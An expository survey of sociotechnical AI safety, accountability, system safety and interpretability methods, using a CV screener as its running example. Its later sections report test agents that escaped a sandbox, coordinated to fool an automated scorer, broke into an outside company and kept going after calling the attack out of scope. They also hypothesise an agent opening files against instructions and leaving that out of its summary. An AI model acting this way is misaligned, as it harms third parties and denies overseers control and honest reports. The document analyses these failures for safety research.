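# Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety and the study of model internals

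## What do accountability research and internals research each try to do?

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work and shape its effects. Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach to AI safety treat AI products as such systems and hold that a product's safety depends on the people and institutions around the model as well as on the model itself. Many of them work on fairness, transparency, audits and redress for people affected by AI. They publish much of this accountability research at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

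Other researchers study the internals of neural networks to explain, predict or change what a model does. They examine its weights, which are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The best-known form of internals research is mechanistic interpretability, and much of the motive for it comes from AI safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the worry that a model can pass its behavioural tests for the wrong reasons and then fail in use.

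An employer that receives several thousand applications for an IT job might buy a screening tool that runs on a language model. The tool scores each CV against the job description, and a recruiter invites people from the top of the list. An accountability researcher asks whom this process rejects, whether they can appeal, and who is accountable for the decision. An internals researcher asks which representations inside the model drive the score, and whether changing those representations changes the score.

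### Who answers to whom

Scholars in science and technology studies, the branch of social science that studies how technologies are made and used, rely heavily on the idea of a sociotechnical system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a mobile phone, which can't make calls without masts, chargers, a network operator, a regulator and a standards body, even though it looks self-contained. Likewise, when a recruiter uses software to screen CVs, what happens to an applicant depends on the software, on what the recruiter does with the score, and on how applicants write their CVs once they know software will process them.

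*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper from the study of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often use "accountability" to mean little more than good behaviour.

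In the hiring case, the actor is the employer, or perhaps the firm that sold the tool, and the forum might be an employment tribunal. The model is neither the actor nor the forum. It can produce text that reads like a justification, but it has no obligation to anyone and cannot face consequences.

For Bovens, accountability requires the possibility of a sanction, which separates being held to account from giving out information at one's own discretion. Some scholars require only reporting and debate. The sanction can be informal, and the forum need not impose it itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. A vendor that posts a fairness report on its website has informed the public, but no particular forum has questioned it. Consulting applicants before the launch does not qualify either,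 because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct.

Accountability researchers often study models from the outside. To learn whom a model that screens job applications would reject, a researcher can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the race or gender the applicant's name suggests, then compare the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) does this for fourteen language models. The method requires no knowledge of what happens between input and output.

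### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits the CV into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at layer ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ − 1 plus layer ℓ's update. Some components move information between tokens, so the word "led" can affect how the model represents "a team of twelve", while others transform the vector at a single token. The last layer produces the score. A researcher with access to the model can copy the activation vector, h, at any layer.

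On its own, h is an unreadable list of numbers. One of the most widely used tools for interpreting it is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. They might run a thousand CVs through the model, label each according to whether the applicant has managed staff, and fit a logistic regression to the vectors from one layer. If the probe does well on CVs it was not fitted to, that layer contains the information in a form that a simple rule can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information. A probe for gender, for example, may succeed simply because the applicant's first name is in the text.

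Researchers would like to say what the parts of h stand for. The obvious candidates are single neurons, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by letting concepts share neurons. So researchers look for directions in the space of activations. If φ is the direction for, say, technical expertise, then the projection of h onto φ measures how strongly expertise is present, and the whole vector is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

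h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

This is a working approximation. Barez and colleagues list a fair number of cases where representations are not linear in this way, so they define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not need the concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, f, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h from f. Training pushes the rebuilt vector, ĥ, towards the original while keeping most of f at zero. In the simplest version it minimises

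‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where λ sets the price of each bit of activity in f. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to settle on something fairly specific, and each has its own direction in the decoder. A researcher then examines the texts that activate an entry most and gives it a label. In the CV screener one entry might turn out to respond to gaps in employment, which nobody had asked about. The label can be wrong, however, and many entries may play no part in the model's behaviour, so what a sparse autoencoder delivers is a list of candidates.

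Researchers test a candidate direction φ by steering. They add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running, replacing h with h + cφ, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the score rises when c is positive and falls when c is negative, the direction has some causal influence on the score. Careful researchers also try random directions of the same length, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output. Ablation instead removes the component of h along φ. Both methods have been applied to hiring. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering an "expertise" direction changes hiring decisions, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes ablating directions that correlate with race and gender.

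Even a successful steering experiment supports a limited claim. The direction may be one of several ways the model represents expertise, and an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that finding a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control of the behaviour.

The usual reason for studying a model's internals as well as testing its outputs is that two models can give identical answers on every test and still compute them differently, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases. For example, an audit of a hiring screener that varies only applicants' names would miss a penalty for career breaks. Auditors could vary career breaks too, which would be easier than studying internals. The case for studying internals is stronger when nobody knows what to vary, or when the model may behave differently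 if its input looks like a test.

### The abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues (2019) made the best-known version of the complaint that technical researchers define their problems too narrowly. They were criticising fair machine learning, which tries to build fairness into algorithms, rather than internals research. They wrote as insiders, since two of the five had co-written one of the papers they criticised.

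"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" starts from abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Research on fair machine learning had treated fairness as a property of systems described this way. The paper argues that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a tool used within one of them cannot be fair on its own. It identifies five mistakes that fair machine learning research can make.

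The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, a judge may see a risk score before deciding on bail. The vendor may guarantee that the score keeps racial disparity below some limit, but the guarantee no longer holds if the judge follows the score only some of the time, or departs from it more readily for some defendants. The same thing happens in hiring. Suppose a tool recommends 30 of every 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the recruiter invites everyone it recommends from group A but only half of those it recommends from group B. The tool recommends both groups at the same rate, but the invitation rates are 30% and 15%, a ratio of 0.5. A US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

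Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a solution from one social setting in another. Programmers value reusable code, and the same classifier can be run on data about job applicants or defendants. But the assumptions behind its definition of fairness may hold for one group and not the other, and Selbst and colleagues add that they may not even hold from one court to another.

The formalism trap is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. ProPublica, a news organisation, found the COMPAS risk score unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while the company behind COMPAS replied that its accuracy was the same for each group. Mathematics cannot settle which measure matters, because that depends on the setting. In hiring, an applicant whom a screener wrongly rejects loses the chance at the job, whereas one it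 wrongly passes only takes up an interview. In a bail hearing, wrongly labelling someone high-risk is the grave error, because it keeps them locked up. Law is also largely about procedure. Failing the 80% guideline in employment law only opens the inquiry. The employer may then show that its test is job-related, and the claimant may answer that a less discriminatory test was available.

The ripple effect trap means failing to see that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. People game measurements, and applicants will surely game a screening tool. When two otherwise similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in their existing struggle with each other.

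The last trap, solutionism, is failing to recognize that the best answer may involve no technology. A researcher who starts with a model and works outwards will never ask whether to build it, so Selbst and colleagues suggest going through the traps in reverse, starting with this question.

The paper makes a conceptual argument supported by case histories, and it does not measure how often the traps do damage. The reasoning behind the framing trap seems sound to me, because a guarantee about a score does not guarantee the outcome when a person decides how to act on that score. The case against building is weaker because it relies on the claim that, where knowledge of the context is incomplete, approximate models are as likely to make things worse as better. The paper offers no evidence for those odds. Its recommendations are also milder than its tone suggests. Modelling every person and institution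 would defeat the purpose of abstraction, so it recommends including at least one social element inside the boundary or, failing that, stating plainly where the boundary lies. FAccT was still publishing work on this theme in 2025, including *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues).

A black-box description of a model leaves out both its internal workings and the setting in which it is used. Internals researchers study the workings but usually still leave out the setting. A steering experiment on the CV screener therefore falls into the framing trap if someone presents it as a finding about who gets hired, but not if they present it as a finding about the screener's score.

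### Three fields and their pictures of society

Accountability researchers and safety researchers started with different views of the world outside the model. Two 2021 papers, by largely the same group, compare AI safety and fair machine learning with a third field, human-in-the-loop autonomy, which designs robots and other automated systems to work around people. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces each field to the danger that alarmed its founders: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for human-in-the-loop autonomy. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares what each field values and how it poses problems, reaches agreement and responds to failure.

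| | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding risk | Extinction | Inequality | Accident |
| Aim | Systems that learn what people want | A fair distribution of decisions | Precise control around people |
| Typical problem | Setting incentives that lead to a chosen end | Classifying people or cases | Keeping a system out of dangerous states |
| Route to agreement | Expert forecasts | Debate that includes those affected | Certification |
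| Response to failure | Prevention by design, with an off-switch | Letting people contest it, or refusing the technology | Stability and backup systems |

Dean and colleagues use self-driving cars to compare three research fields. A safety researcher would model the whole roadway and design incentives to align the behaviour of every road user. Human-in-the-loop researchers would take the laws of motion and human reactions as given, and calculate which manoeuvres could end in a crash. Fair machine learning researchers would care more about recording where crashes happen and who is responsible for them.

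The fields also differ over whose opinion counts. Forecasting favours the opinions of eminent technical researchers. Fair machine learning drew in lawyers and social scientists, and its researchers came to regard people with little power as early witnesses of harm, since harmful technology often reaches them first. That culture led to the field's interest in recourse, a way for people to get a decision changed, and contestability, a way to challenge it.

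These sketches each cover a whole field from a handful of landmark works, and the one of AI safety is now dated. It describes a small community working on game theory and on learning human preferences. Neither paper treats the study of model internals as part of AI safety. The closest topic they mention is "explainability", which both papers at that time classed as fair machine learning, where it arose from concern about procedure.

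Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, find that transparency is a core concern of both AI ethics and AI safety, even though they class 95.4% of the 3,555 papers they collected as disengaged from the other field. Both want opaque systems to be answerable, but they mean different things by it. To an accountability researcher, the CV screener is answerable when the employer must give reasons to somebody who can overturn the decision. An internals researcher would want to identify the representation behind the score and predict what happens when that representation changes. Either aim can be met without the other, since an employer can satisfy a tribunal with reasons unrelated to what the model computed, and a laboratory can trace the score to its source without telling the rejected applicants.

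## Is safety a property of a model or of the system around it?

The argument that safety belongs to the system, and that a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe, rests on two premises. The first is that harm comes about through interactions among parts of the system. A model writes text or takes an action, and then a person, an organisation or another machine does something with the result. The second is that the same model behaviour can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. For example, a fluent, urgent email written by a model may help an office manager or a fraudster, depending on the link that somebody pastes in afterwards.

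This conclusion follows only if the second premise holds for every behaviour that matters. If it holds for writing emails but fails for some other behaviour, a model prone to that other behaviour is unsafe wherever it runs. Even if harm always requires an interaction, as in the first premise, one model may contribute something to that interaction that another would not. Fragility is similarly a property of a glass, even though the glass breaks only when something strikes it.

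### Constraints, controllers and feedback

The premise about interactions comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that treats safety as a result of how a system's parts, including people and management, interact. Its best-known theorist is Nancy Leveson. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies seven of her lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

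Traditional reliability analysis adds up component failures. If a system needs all n of its parts, and part i fails independently with probability pᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

so engineers lower P by making each part more reliable. Leveson's objection is that a system can cause a loss even when every pᵢ is zero. Each part does what its specification requires, and the specifications together are wrong.

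Suppose the CV screener puts any CV it can't read into a folder for manual review, as its designers intended. The recruiter works down the ranked list, as the manager asked, and nobody is assigned to open the folder. Some applicants are never considered even though no part has failed, so reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. High reliability isn't necessary for safety either, since a system that shuts down harmlessly can tolerate a part that often breaks.

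Leveson starts from hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For each hazard, the designer writes a constraint, such as "the employer rejects no application without reading it", and makes a controller responsible for enforcing it. The controller might be software, an operator, a manager or a regulator. It needs a goal that includes the constraint, a way to act on the process, a way to observe the process, and a model of how the process behaves. A hiring manager who can reopen applications but never sees how many went unread has the goal and the power to act, but lacks the feedback needed to enforce the constraint.

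On this account, accidents often happen because the controller's model does not match the process. The controller then takes an unsafe action, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. Organisations also need slower kinds of feedback, such as audits, accident investigations and reporting systems, because their defences decay. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences decay especially under pressure to cut costs, and predictably enough for managers to do something about it.

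Dobbe's main public-sector example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs, did not account for what a false accusation does to a household, and had no safeguards. A more accurate classifier would have produced fewer false accusations, but it would not have given wrongly accused families a way to contest them.

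Dobbe acknowledges that system safety is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a benefits office. Leveson describes a "curse of flexibility" in which software has few physical limits, so designers keep adding functions until nobody can say what it should do or must never do. Dobbe thinks this problem is severe enough in large language models to make them "unsafe by design". In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his reply to an international report by 96 experts, he also calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. This is in tension with the claim that a model alone is neither safe nor unsafe. A charitable reading is that nobody has grounds to call a model safe until someone has specified a use for it.

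### What the crash investigators found

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the technical view against real failures. They looked for actual cases of three problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential 2016 paper by machine learning researchers.

One of the problems is safe exploration, which means keeping a system from causing harm while it is still learning. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The software had not identified her, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Technical researchers had already named the driver's kind of failure "absent supervision", and Uber could already address it by reviewing how drivers behaved, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that managers rarely did so. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that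 its system could not recognise. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, but the design let him stop paying attention for long periods.

The other cases are less like ordinary accidents. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy, so the harm came from making the model rather than from anything it did. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the project from using patient records, so the tool learned from guidelines and journals instead. Then regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project closed before any physician relied on the tool to treat a patient.

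Raji and Dobbe's few cases, chosen because they fit the problems, can't support their conclusion that investigators hardly ever trace such failures to a technical malfunction. They also overstate the Uber verdict when they give the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's 2022 chapter is more exact, reporting that investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing to it. In both crashes, the software failed to detect what was in front of the car, and either a better vision system or an attentive driver might have saved both lives. The cases do show that a safety feature can work as designed but fail to protect anyone because the people it relies on aren't using it.

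### The phishing email

The best-known statement of the argument concerns deliberate misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report that in their own small tests, language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email is an ordinary message asking somebody to open a link before a deadline. The web page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model has no access to that page, so a developer could prevent phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

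They find the same pattern in disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times more than false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a strictly truthful model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context separately. Similarly, somebody trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask questions that any biologist might ask.

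In each example the adversary gives the model only the innocent part of the task, so the model lacks the information it needs to refuse correctly. Any rule it follows will let some harmful requests through, block some harmless ones, or both. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore place most defences where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They would still have outsiders attack models before release, to give early warning of new things attackers can do. They see no value in testing whether a model can be misused, because they think the answer is always yes.

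They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which they want models to refuse to produce because it is harmful however it is used. They originally put non-consensual intimate images in the same class, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They added that many developers refuse all such images anyway and that the trade-off is worthwhile, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. So whether a safeguard belongs in the model often depends on what users would lose from a blanket refusal, which varies from task to task. The biology example also depends on a 2024 judgement that could become outdated: that the hard steps were in the laboratory, where a model could offer only general help.

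Cullen (2024) soon replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with much of the essay but objecting to its blanket statement. Some interventions make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and someone has to work out which level suits each intervention.

### When nobody is hiding the context

A more serious objection concerns cases with no adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The phishing argument depends on a person concealing the purpose of a request. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. It can often infer the purpose of what it is doing, because its input may include its instructions, the files and the results of its own actions.

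Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts, and the agent opens personnel files against its instructions, then omits this from its summary. Nobody downstream turned a harmless output into a harmful one. The agent also depends less on other people to cause harm. The fraudster had to send the email, build the web page and collect the passwords, but an agent with the right tools might do all of that itself.

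A system theorist can reply that "authorised scope" is a social fact, because people decide who may open which files, and one office may permit an action that another forbids. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. Researchers can describe and look for a tendency to disregard whatever limits apply without referring to any particular office. Every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same tendency, although the conditions that trigger it may be absent.

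The claim that model properties are insufficient for safety is easy to confuse with the claim that they are irrelevant. Insufficient means that no model keeps the probability of serious harm low in every setting, while irrelevant means that, in any given setting, the probability is the same whichever model is used. The phishing email and the Uber crash support only the first claim, and none of these authors defends the second. Their slogans are less careful than their arguments, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that aligning models is useless, and Dobbe writes in a 2025 reply that safety can never be designed "solely" into models.

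A model's properties are not enough to establish that it is safe. This is why a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, has to name a use and a setting, and why the three-layer framework of Weidinger and colleagues tests capability first, then evaluates human interaction and systemic impact. But if a model's properties were irrelevant to safety, there would be no safety reason to look inside it at all.

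### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

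In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program and must exploit a specified flaw in it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack's main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it.

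| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | Training rewarded some cheating and probing beyond the task, and both became more common as training went on | Agents often described the attack as out of scope in their reasoning and usually continued |
| Test set-up | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents ran without the safeguards used in products | Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and long runs with many agents let them cooperate |
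| Monitoring | Monitoring of agents' written reasoning had concentrated on coding work, not on research runs like these | Outside the agreed scope |
| Organisation | Staff saw early signs and did not halt the tests for good | Outside the agreed scope |

The top row is the best evidence for the objection about dispositions. Of 533 agents using the message board around the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, calling it social engineering. Wijk and colleagues searched some 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them did so. The missing-context explanation does not fit these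 agents, because their own reasoning included the fact that made the action wrong.

That evidence has weaknesses. The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research prototype, and had far too many transcripts to read themselves. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They caught these agents making errors and say they cannot rule out deception.

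The behaviour also carried over from training to evaluation. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes improvised ways to communicate during training, and that training had reinforced this. The two settings shared some infrastructure as well as a model, so the weights may not explain all of the carry-over, but OpenAI considers the training a likely contributor.

Other evidence suggests that the setting matters greatly. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the same kind of agent runs with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. These experiments are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory. Taken at face value, the results show that whatever tendency the model had depended heavily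 on its surroundings, but not that the tendency was gone. If, for illustration, 5% of 20,000 agents attacked outside systems under test conditions, that would be 1,000 agents, and a hundredfold reduction would leave ten. Ten might still be enough for an attack to succeed if agents can pass on what they find.

The tasks mattered too. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would probably have produced much less of this. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to consider whether the benchmark contributed. That doesn't make their answer wrong, but it means outsiders examined the test set-up and not the company's own response.

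OpenAI's account is the only source on the response, though it is frank in places. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and tightened the controls, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day. Agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July.

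Leveson's scheme fits this sequence rather well. The constraint that agents must not act on systems outside the test was clear enough. The staff could stop a run, and they had some feedback. In June they omitted a control action, and in July they ended one too soon. They seem to have lacked an adequate model of the process. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Responders who thought they had a security hole would patch it and restart, but they might have waited if they had thought a large group of agents was looking for any way out. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings. But hindsight makes warnings look plainer than they were, and Leveson's point about operator error is to ask why the decision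 made sense to the person who made it. The public record is thinnest on that question, since OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes.

A change in any one row of the table might well have prevented the breach. Agents that respected their instructions would have stayed inside the test, even with impossible tasks and faulty controls. OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Stopping the tests in June would also have prevented it, at least for that batch of agents. It therefore makes little sense to treat either the model or the system as the sole cause.

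The remedies differ in how far they reach. Repairing a sandbox protects against escapes from that sandbox. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which the big AI companies' agents escaped from a test, fabricated results or otherwise did something their users had not wanted. There is no count of how often agents behaved properly, so the rate of such behaviour is unknown, but a single badly built test is unlikely to explain all the cases. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A change to the model's dispositions would apply in every setting, provided somebody could establish that the change was real.

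That is difficult to do from behaviour alone. If the production instructions cut the rate of attacks a hundredfold, a developer who tested only under those instructions would see a much better-behaved model, even though its weights were the same. Wijk and colleagues worked from text that the models produced, in transcripts and messages, and had no evidence from the models' internals. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training.

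## Who decides what counts as safe?

Leveson's method begins with someone listing the losses to prevent. This was easy for OpenAI's hacking test, since hardly anyone thinks agents should break into another company's systems. It is harder for the CV screener. The employer wants to avoid overlooking good candidates and wasting interviews, but an applicant might add rejection without a reason, which is not a loss to the employer. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records a worry from a November 2023 meeting at Stanford that Leveson's form of hazard analysis may hide some losses because it assumes the analysts already know which ones they care about.

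### A complaint about the agenda

A few months before that workshop, Lazar and Nelson's *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) raised the same problem for AI in general. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, later co-organised the workshop. Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They begin by pointing out that big AI companies claimed to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models and was planning a summit. Companies and governments were already setting research priorities, and Lazar and Nelson object that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions.

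Lazar and Nelson think the agenda leaves out the social setting. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes their editorial as a call for more research that places the risks of AI within the social systems around it. At Stanford, Lazar said that setting a goal such as safety takes deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

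The editorial claims that "only" a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI. That claim is defensible if the approach includes technical work, as Lazar's Stanford remarks suggest, but too strong if the approach replaces it. The title also raises the question of who has the authority to choose the goals. This is separate from the question of what works, because people could still ask who chose a technical programme's goals even if it met them all.

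### Why more data may not settle it

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that technical work can't choose the goals by itself because "safe" is vague in the way that "heap" is. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal seems to stop it from being a heap. Philosophers disagree about why, and Dobbe and colleagues match three of their answers to three groups of AI researchers.

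Some philosophers think there is an exact boundary between safe and unsafe, but we don't know where it lies. Researchers who want machines to learn human preferences from behaviour similarly assume that a right answer exists and that more data will bring the machine closer to it. For a CV screener, they might study thousands of past hiring decisions. But behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and observing it can amount to surveillance.

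Other philosophers think that nothing in the world fixes the boundary. In AI, the corresponding view is that no single scheme can rank everything people value. Its supporters often respond by refusing a technology outright, as some do with facial recognition. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead to anything better. A third answer is that a word means whatever a community agrees it means. Dobbe and colleagues associate this answer with the many competing definitions of fairness at FAccT. Choosing one of those definitions leaves the disagreement for designers or the people affected to deal with later.

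Dobbe and colleagues' own position draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls two options "on a par" when they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. An employer might have to choose between an accurate screening tool that nobody can explain and a simpler one that gives each applicant a reason. Measuring the accuracy more precisely won't settle that choice. Somebody has to make it, so it matters who does and whether others can object.

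For this reason Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent throughout development. By dissent they mean feedback that challenges the basis on which people agreed to a design, which is more than a complaint that the design works badly. They expect a difficult choice at each stage:

- When developers define the problem, they must include enough people for the result to be legitimate but still arrive at requirements they can build to.
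- When they choose what the model will represent, they can leave out something that matters or include something that shouldn't count.
- When they train and test it, they must ask whether it meets its specification and also whether it behaves safely in real use.
- Once it is in use, people need to be able to leave ("exit") or to press for changes ("voice").

Job applicants can't easily avoid a screener that most employers use, and they may never learn that one rejected them. Dobbe and colleagues want to keep the option of not building the system if dissent persists.

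Dobbe and colleagues' rule for deciding what to settle early is less convincing. Under this rule, developers should resolve in advance any disagreement that would stop the system operating successfully, and leave the rest to the people affected. But what counts as operating successfully is often in dispute. An employer may call a screening tool successful if it halves the cost of hiring, while an applicant may not. Dobbe and colleagues say that this work can't fall to developers alone, but whoever applies the rule must first choose a definition of success, and that choice largely determines which disagreements are left to the people affected.

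### All harms, or mainly the worst ones?

People also disagree about which harms belong to the field of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest answer, the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many safety researchers would agree if asked but often act as if a narrower definition were true. One narrower view, the Catastrophic Conception, is that the field is mainly about large-scale disasters from future systems. Another, the Engineering Conception, which they find in Weidinger and colleagues, is that research counts only if it uses the methods of safety engineering.

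They judge a definition first by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common. Research on how models respond to hostile inputs, for example, applies to present systems as much as future ones. A language model may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a definition that puts these in separate fields would hide their shared cause. The Engineering Conception fails differently, because it excludes philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power, which has been central to AI safety.

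Harding and Kirk-Giannini also test whether a definition helps to reduce harm. They imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows the Safety Conception supports whatever it expects to reduce harm most, while the others automatically rank some useful projects lower. One worry is that work on catastrophes would get less support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that if this work does the most good, the Safety Conception community will favour it.

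The reply is correct but proves little. A community that always chooses the most useful project can't do worse by choosing from a longer list. But real funders have to guess which projects are most useful, and harms that have already happened are easier to count than a disaster that hasn't. A narrow field might protect research that would otherwise go unfunded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic risks won't turn out to have more merit than other safety work, but they don't make the comparison. Their practical points are better. Researchers can check work on existing systems more easily, and a company could use a definition limited to future disasters to talk about safety while resisting regulation.

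They want both kinds of research in the same conferences, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies. Yet even their wide definition of AI safety doesn't settle who decides what counts as safe. They exclude much research on power and legitimacy from AI safety because it isn't about reducing harm, and they treat accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI has harmed. They also observe that safety research usually assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. People could agree to reduce all harms from hiring software and still disagree about whether an unexplained rejection is a harm.

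### How optimising for some people can hurt others

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, told the Stanford workshop that technical safety research already contained an argument for involving more people in deciding what counts as safe. The argument comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a mathematical study of what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete goal.

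In their model, a person cares about L features of the world but can tell the machine about only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one feature only by lowering another. Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every feature left out of its goal will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

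Their second theorem gives further conditions under which the outcome can become arbitrarily bad for the person. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low.

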